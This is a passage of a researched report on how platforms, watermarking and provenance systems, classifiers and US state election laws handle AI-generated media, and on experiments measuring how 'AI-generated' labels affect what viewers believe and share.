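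Moderators can apply a rule based on account behaviour without working out how a video was made or how many people it fooled. Facebook has long used such rules, and Bickert reported that it took down over 5 billion fake accounts in the first three quarters of 2019. But these rules don't cover a user who believes a fake and shares it. The Board found several versions of the Haifa video on Meta's platforms weeks later, none labelled.

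Meta responded to the Board's seven recommendations on May 8, 2026, and declined to write the separate standard. It said its existing crisis procedures already covered another recommendation and that it had partly implemented three more. It said it was studying whether it could carry out the remaining two, which were to use high-risk labels more often and to explain the penalties for non-disclosure. The Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, called the refusal "a missed opportunity for structural clarity".

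The harm a video causes can be hard to judge even when it is plainly fake. In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on an apparently AI-generated clip of a Scottish councillor seeming to excuse rape by refugees. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the majority ordered the clip's removal as hate speech against refugees, while a minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views instead. Members also disagreed about what the misinformation rules would have required, with some favouring a high-risk label, some the ordinary label and some removal.

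Meta's bullying rules also ban "unwanted manipulated imagery" of certain people, such as private adults, but the ban doesn't cover invented conduct, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*. That gap resembles the one in the Biden case.

How something was made can also be evidence of harm. In a case about sexualized impersonation, the Oversight Board recommended that if a sexualized image of a real person is AI-generated, Meta should treat that as a sign that the person hadn't consented.

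### A stronger penalty for hiding AI

In December 2026, Meta tightened its penalties for undisclosed AI use. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook now stops recommending a realistic post if Meta detects AI use that the creator hasn't labelled. The creator gets a notice and can add the label to make the post eligible again, or ask for a review. Creators who repeatedly fail to label AI use face restrictions on their whole profile or Page.

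Instagram adopted the same rule. Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) quotes its explanation that people who come across realistic content want to know whether AI made it. That preference is about how the content was made and doesn't depend on anybody being harmed.

*Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the rule exempts images with minimal edits and obviously unreal material, such as the AI-animated soap operas about fruit that have spread on the platforms. The exemption for minimal edits should spare most of the photographers who complained in 2024. Those whom Meta still flags by mistake now risk losing part of their audience, and Instagram admits that its systems will sometimes be wrong.

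This rule penalizes creators for concealing their use of AI, so an invented picture of a burning city can still be recommended once its creator labels it. A slowed-down recording of a speech doesn't need an AI label.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

TikTok and YouTube already asked users to disclose realistic AI-generated content when NPR published *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). The table compares Meta's December 2026 rule with the other companies' published policies as of early 2026.

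| Rule | Trigger | Exemption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, disclosure | Realistic media made with AI | Obviously unreal content, minimal edits | No recommendations until labelled; account limits for repeat offenders |
| YouTube, disclosure | Realistic content that somebody meaningfully altered or synthesized | Clearly unrealistic scenes, beauty filters, help with scripts | Label added by YouTube; removal or loss of revenue for repeat offenders |
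| TikTok, disclosure | Realistic media that AI generated or significantly edited | Minor edits | Label, restriction or removal |
| TikTok, ban | Misleading AI-made or edited media in listed cases, such as a fake crisis | None for adding a label | Removal |
| X, deceptive media | Altered, fabricated or out-of-context media likely to deceive people and cause harm | Satire and memes that cause no serious confusion | Label, reduced reach, deletion or suspension |
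| X, war footage | AI-made video of armed conflict without disclosure | Disclosed video | 90 days without revenue sharing, then permanent exclusion |

None of the disclosure rules covers the clip from the start of this report that shows the election candidate on a dinosaur, because nobody would take it for real. In these rules, "realistic" is a rough stand-in for "able to deceive", and a moderator can judge whether a clip is realistic without knowing whether it fooled anyone. Meta's platforms, YouTube and TikTok all require disclosure for the generated clip that shows the candidate drunk.

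The platforms' rules differ on the slowed speech. YouTube's wording isn't limited to AI, so it arguably requires disclosure. Meta and TikTok don't require an AI label for it, although Meta's staff could apply the "High Risk" label. On X, the outcome depends on how much confusion or harm a moderator expects, a judgment that a method-based trigger doesn't require.

X's rule on war footage, announced in March 2026, is narrower and targets earnings. The Haifa page would have been an obvious target for such a rule, since it was eligible to earn money from Meta's Stars programme. TikTok's ban on fake crises doesn't guarantee enforcement, as the Haifa video appears to have started there.

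### arXiv limits the number of papers

arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, faced a flood of AI-assisted writing and chose a trigger that ignores AI. Since October 1, 2026, each submitter has been able to post only two papers a month.

Counting a person's submissions is far easier than finding out whether a model wrote them. The cap avoids penalizing a researcher who used AI to tidy the English in one good paper. It also protects moderators' time, since a thin paper takes time to review whether a person or a model wrote it. But the cap restricts someone who has three good papers ready in the same month, and it doesn't stop anyone from submitting two bad ones. Co-authors may be able to get around it by taking turns as the submitter.

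## Establishing how a piece of media was made

arXiv could avoid the question of whether a model wrote a paper by counting papers instead. A platform with an AI label has to answer it for each file, and so does a court with a law on AI-made video. The evidence can come from the person who posted the file, a record stored inside it, a signal hidden in the picture, sound or words, or software that guesses.

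### Asking the person who posted it

A disclosure rule relies only on uploaders honestly ticking a box if they used AI. A ticked box is fairly good evidence that they did, because few people falsely claim to have used AI (though somebody might put an AI label on a genuine clip that embarrasses their candidate). An unticked box is almost no evidence that the media was made without AI, because the uploader may be lying, may have forgotten, or may have copied the video without knowing where it came from.

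Advertisers seem almost never to disclose that their ads contain AI-made media. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. Resemble AI flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-made media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it.

Ordinary creators do better. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. Creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could see who had added each one.

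A video normally loses its disclosure when somebody downloads it and posts it elsewhere. A platform can prevent this by writing its label into the file, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, only TikTok had done so consistently.

### A signed record in the file

Content Credentials are records of which camera, editing program or AI system produced a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The company behind the tool signs the record cryptographically, so software can check who issued it and whether anybody has changed it since. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) contrasts this cryptographic assurance with the statistical assurance that a watermark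 gives.

A valid signature does not show whether a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) separates provenance, which is a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A genuine photograph of a flood in one country can keep valid credentials even if its caption places the flood in another.

The scheme works only if the toolmaker writes the record, each program that handles the file keeps it, and the platform reads it and shows the result. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that people who run open-source generators on their own computers can stay outside the scheme. The record is also easy to lose by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and a platform that re-encodes an upload may drop it.

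A missing record of how a picture was made proves very little, since the picture could be an ordinary photograph from an old phone or a generated image whose record was removed by a messaging app. If nearly every camera signed its pictures, a missing record would mean more, but people with older cameras would then come under suspicion through no fault of their own.

### A signal in the pixels or the words

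A watermark is part of the content, so nobody has to preserve a separate record. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses. After a generator finishes a picture, one neural network makes small changes that people can't see, and a second network looks for those changes later. By 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

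Google tested a version of SynthID for outside companies on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 common kinds of change, such as compression and added noise. When set to flag only 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found 99.98% of the marked ones. Seven competing watermarks scored between about 66% and 91%. SynthID's lowest score was 98%, for the harshest combinations of changes. These results are very good, but they come from Google itself and mostly concern ordinary handling. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible against somebody determined to remove or forge a mark, and that they aimed to make the important attacks difficult and expensive.

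A watermark usually holds less information than a signed record but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI has therefore put both on its images since May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

The generator's owner has to add the mark, and someone has to offer a detector that recognises it. OpenAI's detector looks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools, and OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a file without these signals may still have been made with AI, even with OpenAI's tools. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try one company's detector after another, and many companies don't offer one. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes tests of 13 providers that it ran with the human rights group WITNESS.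 The testers found no public detector for seven of the providers. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. A language model often has several suitable next words, and normally a random number determines which one it writes. Anthropic began marking text to comply with EU law, and its watermark, described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), instead chooses the word using a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. A single match means little, but hundreds together are strong evidence that the text is watermarked.

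A text watermark is weak in short passages and in places where only one word is right, such as most computer code or the title of Newton's most famous book. It survives copying and pasting, and probably light editing, but not a complete rewrite.

### How often platforms notice the signals

To test whether platforms act on these signals, several audits uploaded AI-made files and checked for labels. The first in the table comes from The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Indicator ran the next, and its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second round. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the output of ten AI tools.

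| Audit | Test posts | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files on four platforms | 36 (61%), from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

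The rates seem to be rising, although the audits used different generators and platforms. Instagram's rate went from 14% to 82%, but the later figure comes from 17 files posted by a single account.

The files in the September test were easy cases, since nobody had tried to hide how they were made and 15 of the 17 carried a machine-readable signal. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI's tools, though both had Content Credentials. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026).

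Platforms also remove evidence that others could use. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped the Content Credentials from the video. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms still removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors could read.

Real posts get labels less often than test posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of their collected posts by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for subjects such as war, migrants and Putin, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were much more common on posts found through searches such as "madewithai", whose creators were presumably not trying to hide their use of AI. A rule that relies on these signals therefore works worst on the posts where a label would be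 most useful.

### Guessing from the content

A classifier is software trained on examples to distinguish AI-made content from other content. It works without the cooperation of the generator's owner or the uploader, and it can examine a screenshot, though compression may blur the traces it relies on. A low score for AI origin is weak evidence that a person made something, particularly if the generator is newer than the classifier's training examples. Even a very accurate classifier may not identify which tool was used.

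The Washington Post wrote in 2025 that tools for detecting AI-generated media had proved unreliable and that platforms hadn't widely deployed them. YouTube began labelling videos with its own detection system in May 2026. In the September audit, it labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, so the system was probably useful. But YouTube seems to trust it less than other evidence. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), creators can undo a label they think is mistaken unless it rests on a C2PA record showing that the video was fully generated or on the use of YouTube's own AI tools.

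A classifier's flag is more likely to be correct when AI-made posts are more common. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows its results for 10,000 posts.

| Share of posts made with AI | AI-made posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 28% |

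The classifier is equally good in both rows. In the second, it has far more human-made posts to be wrong about. If b is the share of posts made with AI, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few AI-made posts. If 2% of posts are AI-made, a stricter setting that detected only 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others would be right in about 77% of its flags. A watermark detector as good as SynthID in Google's tests would be right in about 95%, if every AI-made post carried the mark. Checking only posts that users have reported may also help, if AI-made posts are more common among them.

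The same arithmetic also works in reverse for the advertising study. If Resemble AI's software had the error rates in the table, a flag rate of one file in 11 would mean that only about 4.5% of the files contained AI-made media and that slightly more than half of the flags were wrong. The software's real error rates may be much lower. But even with the table's error rates, about 1,600 of the flagged files would contain AI-made media, and two disclosures would still be a very poor record.

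An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-made, but they flagged almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. Today's detectors may well do better, but a school would need to test them on its own students' writing before punishing anyone. Detectors also mistake AI writing for human writing. Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram, a well-known text detector, often misclassified AI-written verse.

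People need a way to object when a platform wrongly labels their work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, had an appeal process for such mistakes. YouTube and Meta have since begun letting creators dispute these labels.

### How much AI makes something "AI-made"

A rule about AI-made media needs a cut-off for how much of a file a model must have produced, even when there is perfect evidence of which tools were used. Many phones use machine learning to reduce noise and sharpen detail in ordinary photographs, and editing programs use it to select a face or remove a stranger from the background. A model's share of a finished picture can therefore range from almost nothing to all of it. A classifier's error rates also depend on the cut-off, since flagging a photograph that software has sharpened is a false alarm only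 if sharpening falls below it.

Signals in a file don't reliably show how much of the work AI did. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that Claude can leave its mark on a file that somebody only asked it to convert. A novel that Claude translates carries the text watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word, even though a person invented the whole story. If a student has Claude plan an essay and then writes it in their own words, the essay may carry no watermark. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

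A cut-off based on the amount of change could treat erasing a speck of dust the same as erasing a pistol from a man's hand, since both may alter the same number of pixels. The photographers who objected to Meta's label were mostly complaining that it was applied to minor edits like dust removal.

Another possible test is whether the edit changed what the picture shows. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues describe them, cropping, colour adjustment and compression don't count, but inserting an object or modifying a face does. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* draws a similar line at "meaningfully altered" content, and the platform mentions smaller changes only in a video's description. These cut-offs treat the dust and the pistol differently. They also require somebody to look at the picture and judge what it means, so they lose some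 of the saved effort that makes a method-based trigger attractive.

Classifying a video also requires deciding which part to judge. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilations of other footage. They judged each of these videos as a whole but gave extra weight to the opening, since many viewers scroll away after it. It would also have been reasonable to call a video AI-made if any scene in it was generated.

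### What a rule about harm has to establish

An official enforcing a harm-based rule can ignore this evidence about tools, but has to work out what a post means to the people who will see it, whether that meaning is false, and whom the post is likely to hurt.

Judging whether a post will fool people may be no harder than judging by eye how it was made. In a study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether a post was generated or manipulated, and 89% of the time on whether such a post would falsely appear authentic. The two scores were almost the same after correction for chance agreement. The comparison slightly favours the second question, because annotators answered it only for posts they had already classed as generated or manipulated. Still, the result suggests that a method-based trigger loses much of its advantage in certainty once the signals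 in a file are gone.

Whether a post is false is separate from whether it looks real. During the war of June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but an attack on the prison had really happened, as the Oversight Board recounts. A rule on AI-made video covers the clip, but applying a rule on false claims would require deciding whether a fabricated video of a real event counts as a false claim.

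Predicting harm requires local knowledge. To decide whether Meta should have removed the Haifa video, the Board considered whether the video might lead Israeli civilians to attack perceived enemies, influence the government's response to Iran, or set communities within Israel against one another. It thought all of these unlikely. Meta had made no such assessment and had relied on outside partners to alert it. Little of the Board's reasoning would apply to a fake video of a riot in Manila, but a watermark detector works the same way in both cities.

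Mistakes about whether something is false are also more serious than mistakes about how it was made. A photographer whose method is misjudged gets a misleading label, but when an official wrongly decides that something is false, a company or a government tells the public that the truth is a lie, perhaps during a war.

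## What an "AI-generated" label does to the people who read it

An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture was made, not whether the event in it happened. Many viewers still treat the label as a judgment about truth, and researchers have run a series of experiments since 2023 to measure this effect.

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) separates two goals that a labelling programme can have. A process label tells viewers how content was made or edited, and a harm label warns them that it may mislead. The AI-made clip of the candidate on a dinosaur would get only a process label, and the slowed-down speech only a harm label.

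One label can't easily serve both goals. A process label has to sound neutral because much AI-made content is harmless. Wittenberg and colleagues argue that such a label probably shouldn't affect how many people a platform shows the post to. A harm label is supposed to put people off, and the platform may want to demote the post as well. If people share a post just as often after seeing a harm label, the label is failing, but a process label with the same result may be working as intended.

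### What people take the words to mean

In 2023 Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine labelling terms fitted twenty kinds of content. Respondents most consistently matched "AI-generated" and two similar terms with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading. They matched "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, even when it was made without AI, according to MIT Sloan.

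Small changes in wording made a large difference. People associated "manipulated" with deception but "AI-manipulated" with the use of AI. Chinese respondents also understood "artificial" very differently from other respondents, which is a problem for a platform that wants to use one label worldwide.

But people who understand a label can still draw further conclusions from it. Respondents told Epstein's team that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened.

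### Process and harm labels on the same pictures

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found to be both AI-made and misleading. Some people saw no label and the others saw one of several. They said how likely they were to share, like or reply to the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim. (Wittenberg went to work for Meta after the research.)

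Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, made a similar comparison with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw six AI-made pictures and six real photographs, and judged whether the event shown in each had really happened. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI-made pictures were labeled.

The table shows how much each label reduced belief, measured in standard deviations to make different rating scales comparable. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th.

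| Experiment | Label | Drop in belief |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | 0.14 |
| | "False" | 0.23 |
| | "Manipulated" | 0.27 |
| United States, December 2023 | "Misleading" and altered | 0.28 |
| | "Misleading" and AI-generated | 0.34 |
| Germany, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | 0.27 |
| | "Misleading" | 0.28 |

In the October experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-Generated" did. The difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance. In the German experiment, "Misleading" and the AI label performed almost identically, but the small print under "Misleading" also said that the picture came from AI. The experiment therefore compared a process label with a label that combined process and harm, so it is weak evidence that a pure harm label would do no better.

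The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. In October 2023, the "AI-Generated" label made almost no difference to people's stated willingness to share a post, while the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced it. The effects in December were smaller, and many were uncertain. The "AI-Generated" label did serve its own purpose well, since people said they learned much more from it than from "Misleading" about how the picture was made.

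Every post in the American experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. A process label on a real platform also goes on true posts.

### True posts lose credibility too

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines were true and some false, and each story had one version by a person and another by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. A "False" label on a false headline lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label had about the same effect on true headlines as on false ones, and it also lowered both measures for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately labelled as AI-generated.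 Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

The second experiment helps explain why. Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant either that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. With either explanation, the label had no clear effect. When they told people that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label did about as much damage as it did with no explanation. So people who see a bare label seem to assume that AI did all the work. The photographers who objected to Meta's first label worried about the same assumption. A platform that knew how much of the work AI did could reduce the problem by saying so.

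*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a penalty of similar size in a better sample. The study surveyed 3,861 British adults, chosen at random from postal addresses, in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a note at the end labeling it as generated by ChatGPT. The note reduced the article's perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short text about what generative AI can do, so the penalty may shrink as the technology becomes familiar.

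The Debrief describes an experiment on science posts in which an AI label could make false claims more believable and correct ones less so. This may be because people trust machines more on technical subjects than on moral or emotional ones. If so, the same label could make a post about vaccines more believable and a post about a candidate's character less believable.

### Knowing the source without changing one's mind

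The British readers who saw the ChatGPT note thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in learning more, but their support for universal basic income didn't change. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues studied this gap between judging a message and being persuaded by it in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). In 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

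About 92% of the people who received a label believed it. On average, the arguments shifted opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. Its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of slightly under two points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small loss of persuasive power, but a loss of more than about a fifth is unlikely.

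The conditions favoured the AI. Gallegos and colleagues called it an "expert" model, corrected its factual errors by hand, and chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. Still, other researchers have had similar results with different material. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, source labels made no significant difference to how effective young people found anti-vaping advertisements. In *From AI labels to trust*, labels made AI-made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or their intention to share them.

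A legislature that wants to weaken AI-written propaganda should therefore expect little from a label that says how it was made. The label may have more effect on the reputation of whoever used the AI. Scott Brennen's team at New York University tested disclosures on political advertisements in 2024 and found that they hurt the candidates who had used generative AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which labelled content got less engagement. Both effects give people a reason not to disclose, and those who disclose anyway are presumably more honest.

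### The posts without a label

A label on some posts can change how people see the rest. Researchers first noticed this with fact-checking. When a platform marks some false stories, people may assume that unmarked stories passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this "implied-truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

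AI labels could produce the same effect in two ways. People might assume that an unlabelled picture is a real photograph, or even that the post's claim is true. The second assumption is more dangerous because a real photograph can have a false caption.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-made pictures and half had real photographs, and half the posts of each kind made true claims. Participants said whether they believed each claim. The table compares people who saw labels with people who saw none.

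| Post | Effect of labels on belief |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | Less belief |
| True claim, AI-made picture | Less belief |
| False claim, real photograph | More belief |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change |

People apparently used the label as a shortcut to decide what was true. The shortcut helped slightly with false claims that had AI-made pictures, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. It hurt in two of the other three cases.

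To measure the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses believes true and false claims equally often and scores zero. Someone who believes 40% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones scores about 0.45. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The difference was only just statistically significant.

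Other evidence on unlabelled posts is mixed. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI-made pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant such effect on headlines. *It Works When It Works* found almost no net effect on political images. It reported that seeing a labelled picture made the next unlabelled one seem more authentic by comparison, but also made people more suspicious in general, and that these two effects cancelled each other out.

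In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a label reduced the perceived authenticity of an AI-made picture by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, while the presence of labels raised that of unlabelled pictures by only about 2. As a rough calculation, the reduction for one labelled fake offsets the increase for four or five unlabelled ones. Platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified by hand, or about one for every two left unlabelled. On these numbers, labels would still reduce belief in deepfakes overall.

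But cheapfakes don't get an AI label either. If unlabelled misleading posts of every kind outnumber labelled fakes by more than about five to one, and each post gets the same number of views, the labels would do more harm than good. The true ratio is unknown. This estimate may overstate the harm, because most of the gain in credibility in the German experiment seemed to go to real photographs, which ought to become more credible. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of that.

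### Doubting real footage

The opposite worry is that constant reminders about AI will lead people to dismiss real footage. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then claim it was AI-generated and hope that enough voters believed the claim.

General warnings about deepfakes seem to make people doubt real videos too. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think any video was fake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two more studies in which warnings made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers couldn't tell them apart.

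A label on one post seems to do much less damage to other posts than a general warning does. Real photographs gained credibility in the German experiment, and true claims with real photographs lost none in Höltervennhoff's. Altay and Gilardi found no loss of trust in news or journalists after people saw labelled headlines, and Wang and colleagues found no increase in general concern about misinformation. This may be because the label shows viewers which post to doubt, which a general warning can't do.

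In one group in Höltervennhoff's survey, every AI-made picture had a label and no real photograph did. Yet 67% of that group said they had noticed AI-made pictures without a label, so they must have suspected some of the real photographs. Being asked may have given them the idea, but the result still shows how ready people were to believe that the labels had missed something.

Mislabelling can damage the credibility of real footage more directly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave another group wrong labels on a third of the posts, and people still relied on the labels. If a news agency's genuine war photograph is mistakenly labelled as AI-generated, some readers will probably stop believing the story.

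### Wanting to know the origin anyway

People can accept most of this evidence and still favour process labels. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content. Wittenberg and colleagues gave three reasons for the process approach in their 2023 brief. Telling people where content comes from may be valuable in itself. Platforms may also find it easier, and less contentious, to estimate how a post was made than to rule on whether it is true. And since Americans disagree sharply about fact-checkers, some may accept a neutral statement about how a post was made but reject a verdict on its truth.

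Most people surveyed want labels. In Höltervennhoff's survey, 75.7% of the people who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. Large majorities of Altay and Gilardi's participants wanted platforms to label AI-generated content, and to label false news as false. They favoured labels even where AI had only written a first draft or improved the style, though less strongly than where it had written the whole article.

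These surveys don't prove that people care about origin for its own sake. Participants in Höltervennhoff's focus groups valued labels partly as protection against deception, which labels provide poorly. Studies of art are better evidence, because a painting contains no factual claim for a label to discredit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when researchers presented them as AI-generated. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw pictures without labels tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whatever the real source. Some would presumably want to know they were wrong, even though nobody had lied to them.

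The argument about even treatment is harder to accept in full, because the label affects readers unevenly even if moderators are neutral. It makes a true report with an AI-made illustration less believable and can make a false story with a real photograph more believable. Stating that the label describes only how a picture was made might help, but Meta's users hardly ever tap its label, so few might read an explanation placed behind it.

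### Years of labels, and labels on nearly everything

Almost all of these results come from surveys in which people looked at a few posts and knew they would be asked about them. Even so, some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the label at first. People scrolling through a feed would presumably miss it more often. Most of the experiments also recorded what people said they would share, which is only a rough guide to what they do share.

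The evidence is particularly thin for news. The systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* included only ten studies with a disclosure cue, and several of those combined the label with other information about who wrote the article.

None of these experiments exposed people to labels for as long as a year. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people might stop noticing labels, as they learned to ignore banner advertisements. People might also learn from experience that the label has little to do with truth, in which case both the benefit and the side effects would fade. The American data from 2023 may already be a poor guide to how people react now, because many people had barely used generative AI then.

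Labels could have a different effect if nearly everything carried one. In an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read identical Airbnb host profiles that were described as human-written or AI-written. The AI description reduced trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of both. If AI helps with most posts and most of them are labelled, the label may barely reduce trust in honest users, but readers will also learn little from it. An unlabelled post would then stand out, and an unlabelled fake might gain much more credibility than it did in the German experiment. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, so researchers there could study people who see such labels every day.

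## State election deepfake laws and the First Amendment

An American state that copied China's labelling rule would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects much false political speech. By late 2025, about 28 states had nonetheless passed narrower laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, counting laws that courts have blocked. Congress has passed no such law, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, saw no consensus emerging among the states.

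### What the statutes require

These laws combine up to seven conditions, concerning the tool, realism, falsity, intent, likely harm, timing and disclaimers. California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, used all seven (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). It covered media "digitally created or modified", with or without AI, so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The media had to show a candidate doing or saying something the candidate never did or said, and had to be "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.

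The law covered only people who distributed the content knowingly and with malice, defined as knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was. The ban applied for 120 days before an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in lettering as large as the largest text in the video. Similar provisions protected election officials and voting machines from fakes likely to undermine confidence in the result.

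Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The law covers only deepfakes whose production was "substantially dependent upon technical means", which excludes human impersonation but perhaps not a slowed-down recording. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the deepfake was likely to have either effect.

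Texas's 2019 law on "deep fake video" never mentions AI. It applies when someone who wants to affect an election makes a video that is meant to deceive and appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality", and has it published within 30 days of the vote. Michigan's 2023 law covers only media produced with AI. It also requires falsity, realism, intent and likely harm, and people can comply by adding a disclaimer.

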